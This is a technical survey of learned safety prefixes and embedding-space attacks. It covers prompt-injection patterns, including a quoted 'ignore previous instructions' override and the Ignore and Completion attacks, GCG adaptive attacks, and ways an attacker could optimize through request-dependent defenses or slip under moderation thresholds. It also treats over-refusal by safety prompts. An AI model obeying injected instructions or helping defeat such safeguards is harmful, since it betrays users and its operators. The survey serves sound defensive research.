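# Learned Safety Prefixes and Embedding-Space Attacks: The Balance Between Attacker and Defender

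## Embeddings, soft prompts and the two players

A safety prefix is a short sequence that a language model's operator places before every input to make the model behave more safely. It can consist of ordinary words or of learned vectors that match no word. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. An attacker with enough access to the model can use the same method to optimize a counter-prefix, a second sequence that cancels the effect of the first.

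A safety prefix is part of the input, which is controlled by whoever runs the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights, including an attacker, can leave the prefix out, and the model then behaves as if it had never been trained. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, present this as a convenience, because a developer who trusts the data and wants the best possible answers can skip their five-vector prefix. The contest between prefix and counter-prefix therefore arises only where someone else adds the safety prefix and the attacker cannot remove it.

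### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces, down to single characters if necessary. The vocabulary, which is the list of possible tokens, is fixed. In Meta's Llama 3 family it has 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token corresponds to one row of a table, and that row is the token's embedding. In the family's 8-billion-parameter model, each embedding is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the table holds about 524 million numbers. After looking up the embeddings, the model computes only with vectors.

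The embeddings are 128,000 isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and no text maps to any other point in that space. But the model's layers accept any vector of 4,096 numbers. They can process the point halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "treaty", for example, even though no text produces it.

Five tokens from this vocabulary allow about 3 × 10²⁵ combinations, with no small steps between them, so an optimizer has to jump from one to another. Free vectors can be changed gradually, and calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each number.

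Most chat models are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right; lecture slides from Stanford (2025) list GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) also calls this approach causal or autoregressive language modeling. The central operation is attention. In the simplified version that Stanford teaches, the model computes at each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, giving more weight to those that resemble the current vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

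Because of this order, every later position can draw on a prefix placed at the very start, including the positions where the model writes its answer. It also means that the internal vectors at the prefix's own positions do not depend on what comes afterwards, so an attacker whose text comes later cannot alter them and can only influence how later positions use them.

### Soft prompts

The technique behind learned prefixes is older than their use for safety. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted a cheap way to adapt one large model to many tasks. In ordinary prompting, a person chooses some words $P$ and puts them before the input $X$, hoping to raise the probability of the right answer $Y$:

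$$\Pr_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the embeddings of $P$ come from the model's own table. Prompt tuning drops that last restriction. The prompt gets parameters of its own, $\theta_P$, and the quantity to maximize becomes

$$\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

with $\theta$ frozen. If the input has $n$ tokens and each embedding has $e$ numbers, the input is an $n \times e$ matrix. A soft prompt of length $p$ is a $p \times e$ matrix stacked on top of it. During training, the computer runs an example through the model, measures how improbable the model found the right answer, and traces the error back through the frozen layers to the prompt. Then it adjusts the prompt's numbers and nothing else. Lester and colleagues did this for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each.

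A soft prompt of five vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has only 20,480 trainable values. T5-XXL, the largest model in the study, has 11 billion weights, more than half a million for each of those values. In T5-XXL, prompt tuning with the default 100 vectors did as well as retraining all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. In smaller models, soft prompts did worse than full retraining.

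A few vectors can substantially change a large model's behavior, at least on one well-defined task. Each SuperGLUE prompt served a single task, but a safety prefix has to work across whatever instructions people give, and it should change the model's responses to harmless ones as little as possible. T5 also has a separate encoder that reads the input, unlike decoder-only models, though the same method works in both designs.

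The meaning of the learned vectors is mostly unclear. Lester and colleagues found that prompts initialized with the names of a task's answer categories tended to stay close to those words, but could interpret little else. The vectors need not resemble the embeddings of real words. Those in DefensiveTokens are more than a hundred times as large as ordinary embeddings, measured by the sum of their absolute values.

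### Defender and attacker

The model's input is $[t; x; a]$, where $t$ is the defender's prefix, $x$ is ordinary text and $a$ is whatever the attacker adds, though $a$ may also come earlier or in the middle of $x$. The defender chooses $t$ once, to make safe answers likely across a wide range of inputs, and cannot change it in response to an attack. The attacker chooses $a$ afterwards and may need only one input that works.

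If $a$ can consist of arbitrary vectors, the attacker is doing prompt tuning with the opposite aim. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) define an embedding-space attack as one where the attacker keeps the weights frozen and optimizes input vectors until the model begins to give the harmful answer. They don't limit how far the vectors can be from real embeddings, because they wanted to know the worst the model could do. An attacker limited to text has the same goal but must use a much less efficient search.

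A defender can try to anticipate this by training $t$ against attacks optimized during training, which makes the task a min-max problem.

### Who the hostile party is

In a jailbreak, a hostile user asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as a guide to breaking into a secure network, and adds whatever might make the model comply. In a prompt injection, the user is on the defender's side, and a third party attacks through text that the model reads as data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the grammar corrected in a paragraph about running a marathon. The paragraph ends with an order to ignore previous instructions and print the word "Hacked".

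Injection is possible because a model receives one undifferentiated sequence of tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Developers insert special markers between instructions and data, but the markers are also vectors in that sequence, and a model treats the two differently only to the extent that it was trained to. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models could not reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted text, even with markers around each.

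People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "prompt injection" for any input that overrides the developer's instructions, including input from the user, and calls the third-party version "indirect". The narrower usage, in which an injection always comes from a third party, suits the study of prefixes better because the main issue there is who wants the prefix to work. In an injection, the developer and the user both want the prefix in place, and the attacker controls only part of the data. In a jailbreak, the user wants the prefix gone. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to injection and state that their defense does not apply when the user is malicious.

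Jailbreaks and injections also differ in the harm they cause. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks mostly concern content dangerous to the public, while injections tend to hurt particular users. For example, a model with access to someone's accounts might leak private data, delete files or send e-mails the user never wanted.

### Measuring an attack

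The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the unwanted behavior. The rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. In the "Hacked" test, which has 208 cases, Chen and colleagues count a success when the reply begins with that word, and report the highest rate among several wordings of the attack. Harmful requests have no such clear criterion. Schwinn and colleagues searched replies for typical phrases of refusal, which is quick but can count a page of nonsense as a success, so they also ran a classifier that rates how toxic a reply is. However, an attack can fool the classifier as well as the model.

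The number of tries matters at least as much. Schwinn and colleagues define a cumulative success rate over $n$ test cases,

$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if at least one of the model's replies in case $i$ gives the attacker what they wanted, and 0 otherwise. Against the model Llama 2, their attacks on single requests succeeded 68.5% of the time when they judged only the first reply that began as intended. When they counted a success at any point during the optimization, the figure was 100%.

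A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the arithmetic explains why Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

The choice of attacks in the test also matters. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the specific defense being tested. If $S(a, d)$ is the success of attack $a$ against defense $d$, the defense's security is measured by the maximum of $S(a, d)$ over all attacks available to the attacker. The average over a list of old attacks can be close to zero even when this maximum is close to one, and an attacker who knows the defense will look for the most successful attack.

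Nasr and colleagues showed how wide this gap can be by attacking 12 published defenses with methods tuned to each. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defense closest to a safety prefix was RPO, a defensive prompt found by gradient-based optimization. An attack in which a language model learned by trial and error to write better jailbreaks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. The lowest success rate was 71%, against a filter that screens inputs for injections. The figures can't be used to rank the defenses because the benchmarks varied between them. Even a low success rate would not have proved a defense secure, because a stronger attack might exist.

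Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample compute. In their view, a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in 24 hours is not really computationally secure. That is a sensible standard for security, but it ignores how many resources the attack and the defense each required. The offense-defense balance is the relation between the resources an attacker needs to succeed and those a defender needs to prevent it. It favors the defender if the attacker needs more than one unit of effort to match each additional unit of defensive effort, and the attacker if it takes less than one. Here, a defense is durable if it still works against an attacker who knows it, adapts to it and can use compute comparable to the defender's.

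### What the attacker can reach

NIST classifies attackers by what they control. Some can only query a model, some can plant text in documents or web pages that the model will read, and some can change the model itself. NIST separately classifies attackers by how much they know about the model, from full knowledge of the weights (white-box) to almost none (black-box). For a safety prefix, it is more useful to distinguish attackers by what kind of input they can place beside the prefix and whether they know the prefix.

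| Access regime | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can submit or change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything inside the model | Any input, the weights, and whether to include a prefix at all |
| Embedding input | Varies; may include the weights of a public model | Arbitrary vectors, while the operator adds the prefix |
| Images | Varies; may include the weights and the image encoder | Pixels, which the encoder turns into vectors |
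| Text, known prefix | The prefix, and perhaps the weights | Real tokens only |
| Text, secret prefix | The model's replies, and perhaps the weights without the prefix | Real tokens only |

Image attacks fall between attacks on vectors and attacks on text. An encoder cuts the image into patches and converts them into vectors, which enter the model alongside the word embeddings. The attacker can adjust pixels in fine steps, but can reach only vectors that some image can produce.

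An attacker limited to text can still know a lot about the defense. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has the exact numbers of the prefix and can compute gradients through the model, but can affect the running application only by planting text in its data. Such an attacker might optimize a string on a downloaded copy of the model with the prefix in place, then post the string on a web page.

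Secrecy may not last. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Those prompts were text, and a soft prompt has no wording to repeat, so the figure does not directly apply to soft prompts. How much an attacker gains from knowing the defense also varies. MELON, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the scheme and 95% with full knowledge.

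## How safety prefixes are learned

To learn a safety prefix, a defender collects example inputs, chooses a target for each, and uses gradient descent to adjust the prefix until the frozen model comes close to those targets. For DefensiveTokens, the five-vector prefix against prompt injection, the targets are complete responses. For two other methods, the targets are quantities inside the model. Some newer defenses compute new vectors for each request instead of using a single prefix.

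### Training DefensiveTokens

Chen and colleagues started from a public collection of about 51,000 instructions and replaced its responses with ones written by the undefended model. They then left half of the samples unchanged and added an injected instruction to the data of the other half.

The injections are split equally between two handwritten patterns. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) rebuilt the method for a model that merges citizens' opinions into a consensus statement, and identified the patterns as the "Ignore" and "Completion" attacks. An Ignore attack tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A Completion attack gives a fake answer to the user's task, so that the task looks finished, and then adds a new instruction.

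The target for an attacked sample is still the response the model wrote before the injection was added. In a case like the "Hacked" example, that would be the corrected paragraph.

Let $x$ be the input, with or without an injection, $y$ the target response and $t$ the prefix. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x,y) = -\log p_{\theta,t}(y \mid [t;x]) = -\sum_i \log p_{\theta,t}(y_i \mid [t;x], y_{<i})$$

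The loss falls as the model, with the prefix in place, gives the target response a higher probability. The sum runs over the response tokens $y_i$, each of which the model predicts from the input and the response so far. Gudiño-Rosero's version explicitly excludes the input tokens from the loss, so the vectors can't lower it by making the user's text easier to predict.

The unchanged half of the data keeps the prefix from degrading ordinary answers. The undefended model wrote those answers and already assigns them high probability, so a prefix that alters them raises the loss. In the attacked half, the prefix has to make the same answers probable despite the injection. An ideal prefix would change only the model's reaction to injected instructions.

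This is also why the labels come from the model itself. If someone else had written the responses, training would also push the vectors to reproduce that writer's style, changing ordinary answers without improving security. Chen and colleagues call labels written by the model itself crucial for keeping it useful, and also used such labels to train the fine-tuned models in their comparison.

The five vectors begin as random numbers from a normal distribution. One pass through the data took an hour on four A100 GPUs. Training the prefix takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, because the error has to travel back through every layer of the model to reach the prefix. The prefix saves resources at deployment, because an operator can process protected and unprotected requests with the same weights, even in the same batch.

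### Handwritten and optimized injections

Chen and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their largest test, TaskTracker, has about 31,000 cases, with injections at various positions in the data. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 27% of cases on average. With DefensiveTokens, the average was 0.24%, about the same as for fine-tuned models (0.20% to 0.51%). With defensive prompts written in ordinary words, the average stayed above 11%.

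The usefulness of the answers hardly changed. On AlpacaEval2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Results were less consistent when the model had to call software tools. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the average ASR fell from 26.6% to 5.2%, but for Qwen2.5 it fell only from 23.5% to 15.8%. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5's ASR to between 0.5% and 5.5%.

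All these injections were handwritten. Chen and colleagues also used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens for an attack string. The attack was adaptive, meaning that the search ran with the five vectors in place. They put the string after the order to print "Hacked" and optimized it to make that reply as probable as possible.

The comparison includes two fine-tuning methods, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains the model on the same half-attacked data with the same loss. SecAlign also lowers the probability of the response that follows the injected instruction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives GCG's success rate in percent.

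| Model | No defense | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7 | 37.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 46.2 | 64.9 |
| Average | 95.2 | 48.8 | 38.4 | 28.8 | 37.4 |

Chen and colleagues describe their prefix as comparable to fine-tuning. That is fair for handwritten attacks, but under GCG it depends on the model. On Llama 3, the prefix let through about eight times as many attacks as the weakest fine-tuned version, while on Falcon3 it did better than both LoRA versions. The model mattered at least as much as the defense, since no defense in the table kept GCG's success rate below 46% on Falcon3 or Qwen2.5.

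On the same 208 cases, handwritten attacks got past DefensiveTokens only 1.7% of the time on average. The training data probably explain much of the gap. They contain two fixed attack patterns and no optimized strings, so the loss does not reward resistance to optimized strings. The 48.8% is a lower bound on what an attacker with this access could achieve.

Even so, the prefix did better than any defensive prompt written in ordinary words. One common defense repeats the user's task after the data, and GCG defeated it in 99% to 100% of cases. Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a defensive prompt over 150 rounds of feedback. GCG still succeeded against the rewritten prompt about 69% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5's win rate on AlpacaEval2 dropped from 32.7% to 13.8% with that prompt.

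### Number, position and starting point

The number of vectors needed depends on the model. Chen and colleagues tested different numbers against the handwritten attacks on the "Hacked" test. One vector cut the ASR on Llama 3.1 from 69.2% to 0.5%. On Falcon3, one vector reduced it only from 84.6% to 70.2%, while five brought it to 4.8% and twenty to 0.5%, with a 2.4-point drop on AlpacaEval2. Qwen2.5, however, did slightly worse with twenty vectors than with five. These comparisons leave out GCG, so they don't show whether a longer prefix would resist an optimized attack better.

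Position made a much larger difference to usefulness. Llama 3.1 won 28.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval2 with five vectors at the start of the input, but 5.1% with five trained for the end. No attack succeeded against the second version, but its answers were so poor that this protection is of little use.

In a decoder-only model, vectors at the start cannot attend to what comes after them, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggest. Later positions attend to them instead. Vectors at the start can therefore influence how the model processes the instruction and the data before the response begins, which vectors at the end cannot do.

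Random starting values worked better than the embeddings of real text. With one vector on Llama 3.1, the ASR was 0.5% from a random start and 7.7% when the vector started as the embedding of a space character. With twenty vectors, starting from a written safety instruction stopped every attack but reduced the share of wins from 29.0% to 25.7%. Lester and colleagues had found that starting from text worked best for ordinary prompt tuning. Random vectors begin much larger than word embeddings, and Chen and colleagues think this helps the optimizer reach the very large vectors it ends up with.

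The method is also sensitive to the other training choices. With the SecAlign loss, a single vector stopped all the attacks, but the win rate fell to 18.7%. With five vectors and a tenth of the recommended learning rate, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. Repeating the recommended procedure gave fairly stable results. Over five runs for Llama 3.1, the attack success rate on a 9,100-case test ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%.

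All these results concern prompt injection by an attacker who cannot alter or remove the prefix. Chen and colleagues claim protection only against prompt injection. They measured usefulness on only a few benchmarks, and give this as a reason to keep the prefix optional.

### Aiming at the model's internal state

Defending against jailbreaks requires a different kind of training signal. The defender wants the model to refuse some requests and answer others, but a prefix can easily make refusal more likely for both. Zheng, Yin and colleagues examined why this happens with handwritten safety prompts in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), using eight 7-billion-parameter chat models.

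A safety prompt might help a model recognize harmful requests, or it might simply make the model more likely to refuse. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers built 100 pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as constructing a false story to deceive people and constructing a bridge. They then compared the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) at the last position of each question after the final layer.

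The hidden states of harmful and harmless questions were easy to tell apart without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, toward more frequent refusals. Llama 2's chat model refused 4 of the 100 harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21 with its official one. The second explanation fits these results better.

Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), the method that Zheng and colleagues developed from this finding, tries to move the two groups apart. It first compresses each hidden state to four numbers that capture most of the relevant variation. A simple classifier on these numbers, $f_r$, estimates how likely the model is to refuse. The direction in which $f_r$ rises fastest is the refusal direction. Training starts from the embeddings of a handwritten safety prompt. If $x_0$ is the hidden state with that original prompt and $x_t$ the hidden state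 with the current version $t$, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r(t) = -l\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \Delta = f_r(x_t) - f_r(x_0)$$

Here $l$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the new prompt moves the hidden state toward refusal for harmful requests and away from refusal for harmless ones, relative to the old prompt.

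Another term penalizes movement in the dimensions that the four numbers don't cover. Without it, the models' average score on an earlier version of AlpacaEval fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. A third term, meant to preserve the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, made little difference.

Since the target is a direction, DRO needs no model responses to imitate, and Zheng and colleagues trained it on only 200 questions. Starting from a handwritten prompt, it reduced average compliance with harmful AdvBench requests across the eight models from 10.3% to 1.4%. Refusals of harmless questions also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. Ordinary prompt tuning on the same 200 questions left compliance at 6.8% and made the answers less useful.

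The learned vectors stayed close to their starting point. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each one with the nearest real token, they got almost exactly the original prompt back. DefensiveTokens, by contrast, have very large vectors, so a working safety prefix can lie either near real text or very far from it.

DRO's test against jailbreaks was weak. Zheng and colleagues took GCG strings optimized against Llama 2's chat model and reused them on all eight models without adapting any to DRO. Compliance fell from 13.3% with the handwritten prompt to 3.1% with DRO. For OpenChat 3.5-1210, they measured 4% compliance under GCG with DRO in place, but Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) later measured 58% in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*. The two tests used different prompts and judges, though the rates for the undefended model were similar, at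 67% and 69%.

### A dial between safety and refusal

DRO depends on a classifier that someone has to fit first. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, replaced it with a number that comes straight from the model's activations. They take the last position before the response and record the vector that enters a layer's feedforward block, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. They do this once with the safety instruction in the input ($A_{\text{safe}}$) and once without it ($A_{\text{clean}}$). Then they compute

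$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{safe}}\rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert}\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. They call $\lambda$ the safety eigenvalue and treat it as a measure of how strongly the instruction affects the model. At $\lambda = 1$ the instruction should have almost no effect. Strictly, $\lambda$ misses any change at right angles to $A_{\text{clean}}$, so this reading is only safe when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Dherin and colleagues report that they did throughout training.

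The aim is an instruction with a strong effect on harmful requests and a weak one on harmless requests. With the functions they chose for their experiments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\lambda^2\right] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[(1-\lambda^2)^2\right]$$

averaged over a range of layers. The first term rewards a large $\lambda$ on harmful requests. The second penalizes any departure from 1 on harmless ones. The suppression weight $\rho$ sets their relative importance, so a developer who worries more about unnecessary refusals can increase it.

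Dherin and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests held out for the final test. Their ASR is the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refused. They started from a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tried 16 values of $\rho$ between 0 and 5,000. At values up to 5, the ASR dropped below 2% but over-refusal rose above 50%. From about 1,000 upward, the results were close to those of the original instruction.

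At some values in between, the learned instruction improved on the original in both respects. Dherin and colleagues also added a suppression weight to DRO and ran it in the same setting.

| Instruction on Gemma 3 1B | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.53% | 11.59% |
| Handwritten | 13.81% | 19.59% |
| Safety Operator, all embeddings trained, $\rho = 10$ | 9.95% | 15.55% |
| Safety Operator, handwritten text plus trained suffix, $\rho = 2000$ | 9.13% | 20.92% |
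| DRO, $\rho = 5$ | 8.92% | 10.66% |
| DRO, $\rho = 0$ | 0.20% | 61.53% |

DRO, the older method, produced the better single result, but the Safety Operator was more predictable. Of the Safety Operator versions that looked better than the handwritten instruction during training, 10 of 11 were still better on the final test, compared with 88 of 137 for DRO. DRO also had more chances of a lucky result, because it had more candidates and the table shows the versions that did best on the test itself. The test used 100 harmful requests, so an improvement of four percentage points is only about four requests, and small differences in the table mean little.

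The same loss can also be used to choose real tokens, which matters for services that accept only text. Adding an unreadable string of tokens after the handwritten instruction reduced the ASR by 2.8 points and over-refusal by 3.6. When Dherin and colleagues required fairly readable English, only 31 of 65 promising versions held up on the final test. How well the results carried over to other sets of requests depended on the form of the instruction, and no form did well on every set.

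These experiments show that one number, $\lambda$, can control how often a small model refuses. They provide little evidence about attacks, because they used ordinary harmful requests and included no search for ways to lower $\lambda$. An optimized attack might lower it, or might get an answer while $\lambda$ stays high.

### New vectors for each request

A fixed prefix has to suit every request, harmful or not, so several recent defenses make the vectors depend on the request. In *Sysformer* (2025), Sharma, Jin and colleagues train a small transformer that sits in front of the frozen model. It takes the embeddings of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and of the user's request, and outputs a modified system prompt of the same length. Two rounds of attention let the request influence each vector of the new prompt.

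Training changes only the small transformer. The target output is a fixed refusal sentence for harmful requests and a helpful answer, either from a template or from the model itself, for harmless ones. Optional loss terms keep the new system prompt close to the original and make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate inside the model.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, Sysformer widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in all five models studied. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini refused 10% of harmful requests with an ordinary system prompt, 17% with a fixed soft prompt trained on the same losses, and 90% with Sysformer, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 20%. Llama 3.1 already refused every harmful request, but also 30% of the harmless ones. With Sysformer, it refused 3% of the harmless requests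 and all but one of the harmful ones. Each rate is based on only 30 requests, so one request changes it by more than three percentage points.

Obidov and colleagues intervened deeper in the model with Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO). They first find the layer where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ most, which was roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through each model. A two-layer network then produces one new vector from the hidden state at the last position of the request. The method inserts this vector after the request, in the input to the next layer, and reuses it for the whole response. Like a learned prefix, the vector is a small trained addition to what a model with frozen weights processes, though it is not strictly a prefix.

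The targets are again refusals and helpful answers. The training set included 50 jailbreak examples, some produced by GCG and some written by people. Obidov and colleagues tested five models on nine types of attack, seven of which were not used in training, with 230 prompts for each. The average ASR fell from 71.2% to 1.0% on OpenChat and from 59.5% to 0.4% on a DeepSeek model. The models still answered 93% to 98% of harmless requests written to look dangerous, such as one from a student who had "bombed" a test.

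A control experiment by Obidov and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that the request-dependent part matters. They trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. On OpenChat, 79% of attacks succeeded against the fixed vector, more than with no defense. It also did worse than no defense on Llama 3. A fixed prefix at the input might have done better, but this comparison isolates the benefit of computing the vector from the request.

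Sysformer was much less effective against jailbreaks. After training on plain harmful requests, it gave no clear improvement over the simpler prompts on 16 types of attack. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six of these types to the training data. They report that most models learned to refuse almost all jailbreaks on JailbreakBench. In their wider test, with 28 types of attack, average refusal rates were lower, ranging from 48% for the model Zephyr to 73% for Mistral.

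Neither study describes an attack optimized against the finished defense. Sharma and colleagues took their attacks from an existing collection. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, but don't report running GCG with the small network in place. Their zeros show how well the network handles familiar kinds of attack prompts, but not how it performs when an attacker uses the network's own gradients.

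### Optimizing the request itself

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the embeddings of the user's request until the model's response becomes harmless, without training anything in advance. They score each response with OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, and take the highest score. They then adjust the embeddings to reduce $\Phi(X) = h(f(X))$, where $X$ is the matrix of the request's embeddings, $f(X)$ is the response and $h$ gives the response's highest score.

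The moderation service returns scores but no gradients, so the method has to estimate the direction of improvement. It adds a little random noise to the embeddings, generates a response, and checks how much the score changes. Averaging over $N$ such trials gives

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

where $U_i$ is random noise and $\mu$ sets its size. Noise that raises the score gets a positive weight and noise that lowers it a negative one. The method then takes a step against $g$, keeps the result close in direction to the original embeddings, and tries again. It stops when the score is below 0.1, or after ten steps.

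On 2,000 jailbreak-style harmful requests, the moderation service flagged 218 of Llama 3.1's responses before the procedure and none after it. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the remaining flagged responses to the model's weaker safety training or smaller embeddings. In the other four models, the procedure eliminated flagged responses on all three test sets, usually within about two steps. Each adjusted vector was still nearest to its original token, so converting the vectors back to text would have returned the user's own words.

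The result is weaker than it looks because the same service guided the search and graded the outcome, so if the service underrates the harm in a response, the method counts that response as a success. Three competing defenses left between 85 and 199 flagged responses on Llama 3.1, but none of them had optimized for the score used in the comparison. Responses were also short, at 128 tokens.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested fixed sets of requests, so no attacker adapted to the procedure. They did try to make responses more harmful by running it in reverse, but this failed. They interpret the failure as a sign that safety training has made the region around ordinary requests hard to attack. However, their small random search is a weak attack compared with the one Schwinn and colleagues used to break Llama 2, which relied on exact gradients and unrestricted vectors.

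### Who has the last move

Against a fixed prefix, the attacker has the advantage of moving second. A defender who produces new vectors after seeing the request has still committed in advance to the rule that turns requests into vectors, even though the defender now seems to move second.

Suppose $S$ measures the attacker's success and $r$ is the rule. Against a fixed prefix $t$, the attacker looks for

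$$\max_a S([t; x; a])$$

Against a prefix that depends on the request, the problem becomes

$$\max_a S([r(x,a); x; a])$$

The prefix now changes with every attempt, but an attacker who knows the rule $r$ can calculate how, and can optimize through the rule as through any layer of the model. This is straightforward in principle for Sysformer and DDPO, since both rules are small neural networks that the attacker can compute gradients through. An attacker limited to text could use the same gradients to choose tokens, as GCG does.

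A responsive prefix also creates a new vulnerability. Later text cannot alter a fixed prefix, but Sysformer computes the prefix partly from the request, so a suitable request might produce a weak one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect such attacks to be hard to construct, because the small transformer works with simple features of the embeddings and doesn't reason about meaning. That may hold for prompts written by hand, but gradient-based attacks don't depend on meaning.

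DDPO's rule depends on a single hidden state at one layer. An attacker would look for wording that makes this state resemble that of a harmless request but still gives the rest of the model enough information to produce the harmful answer. If such wording exists, the network would produce the kind of vector it learned for harmless requests, which encourages a helpful response.

The same reasoning applies to Test-Time Safety Alignment, even though it runs a new optimization each time. Its fixed rule includes the moderation service and the threshold of 0.1. A harmful answer that scores below the threshold goes out unchanged, so an attacker can look for harmful answers that the service scores too low. The random noise doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can optimize the average result over many runs. The lack of gradients slows the search, but the attacker can still use trial and error.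 MELON, which also runs a new check on each request, did not withstand an attack by Nasr and colleagues.

Request-dependent defenses can still help. They can separate harmful from harmless requests better than a fixed prefix, and an attacker may have to get past the rule while still obtaining the answer. They can also slow down attacks. Test-Time Safety Alignment took about 12 seconds per request on Llama 3.1 when it had to intervene, so a thousand such attempts in sequence would take more than three hours. Measuring how much these obstacles hinder an attacker requires an adaptive attack, and that measurement is still missing for all three defenses. A defender can also respond to successful attacks by retraining the rule, but the attacker can then start again on the new version.

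## How attackers optimize embeddings

An embedding-space attack keeps the model's weights frozen, as safety-prefix training does, and uses almost the same loss with a different target. The attacker's target is the opening of an answer that safety training taught the model not to give, whereas the target for DefensiveTokens was the model's ordinary answer.

### The objective

Let $x$ be the request, $a$ the vectors the attacker controls and $y$ the target opening. The attacker looks for

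$$\min_{a}\,\mathcal{L}(a;x,y), \qquad \mathcal{L}(a;x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid [x; a])$$

The target is usually one sentence that agrees to the request and restates it, beginning with something like "Sure, here is". In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues placed the free vectors after the request. They did not change the request's embeddings because they expected that to degrade the answers.

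If $z$ is everything that follows the opening, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p_\theta(y,z \mid [x;a]) = p_\theta(y \mid [x;a])\; p_\theta(z \mid [x;a],\,y)$$

The optimizer raises only the first factor. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, left the second to the model, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The attacker therefore needs only a request and a stock opening, not examples of harmful text. However, the loss doesn't measure whether $z$ is harmful, or even coherent.

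### Why gradients make the search cheap

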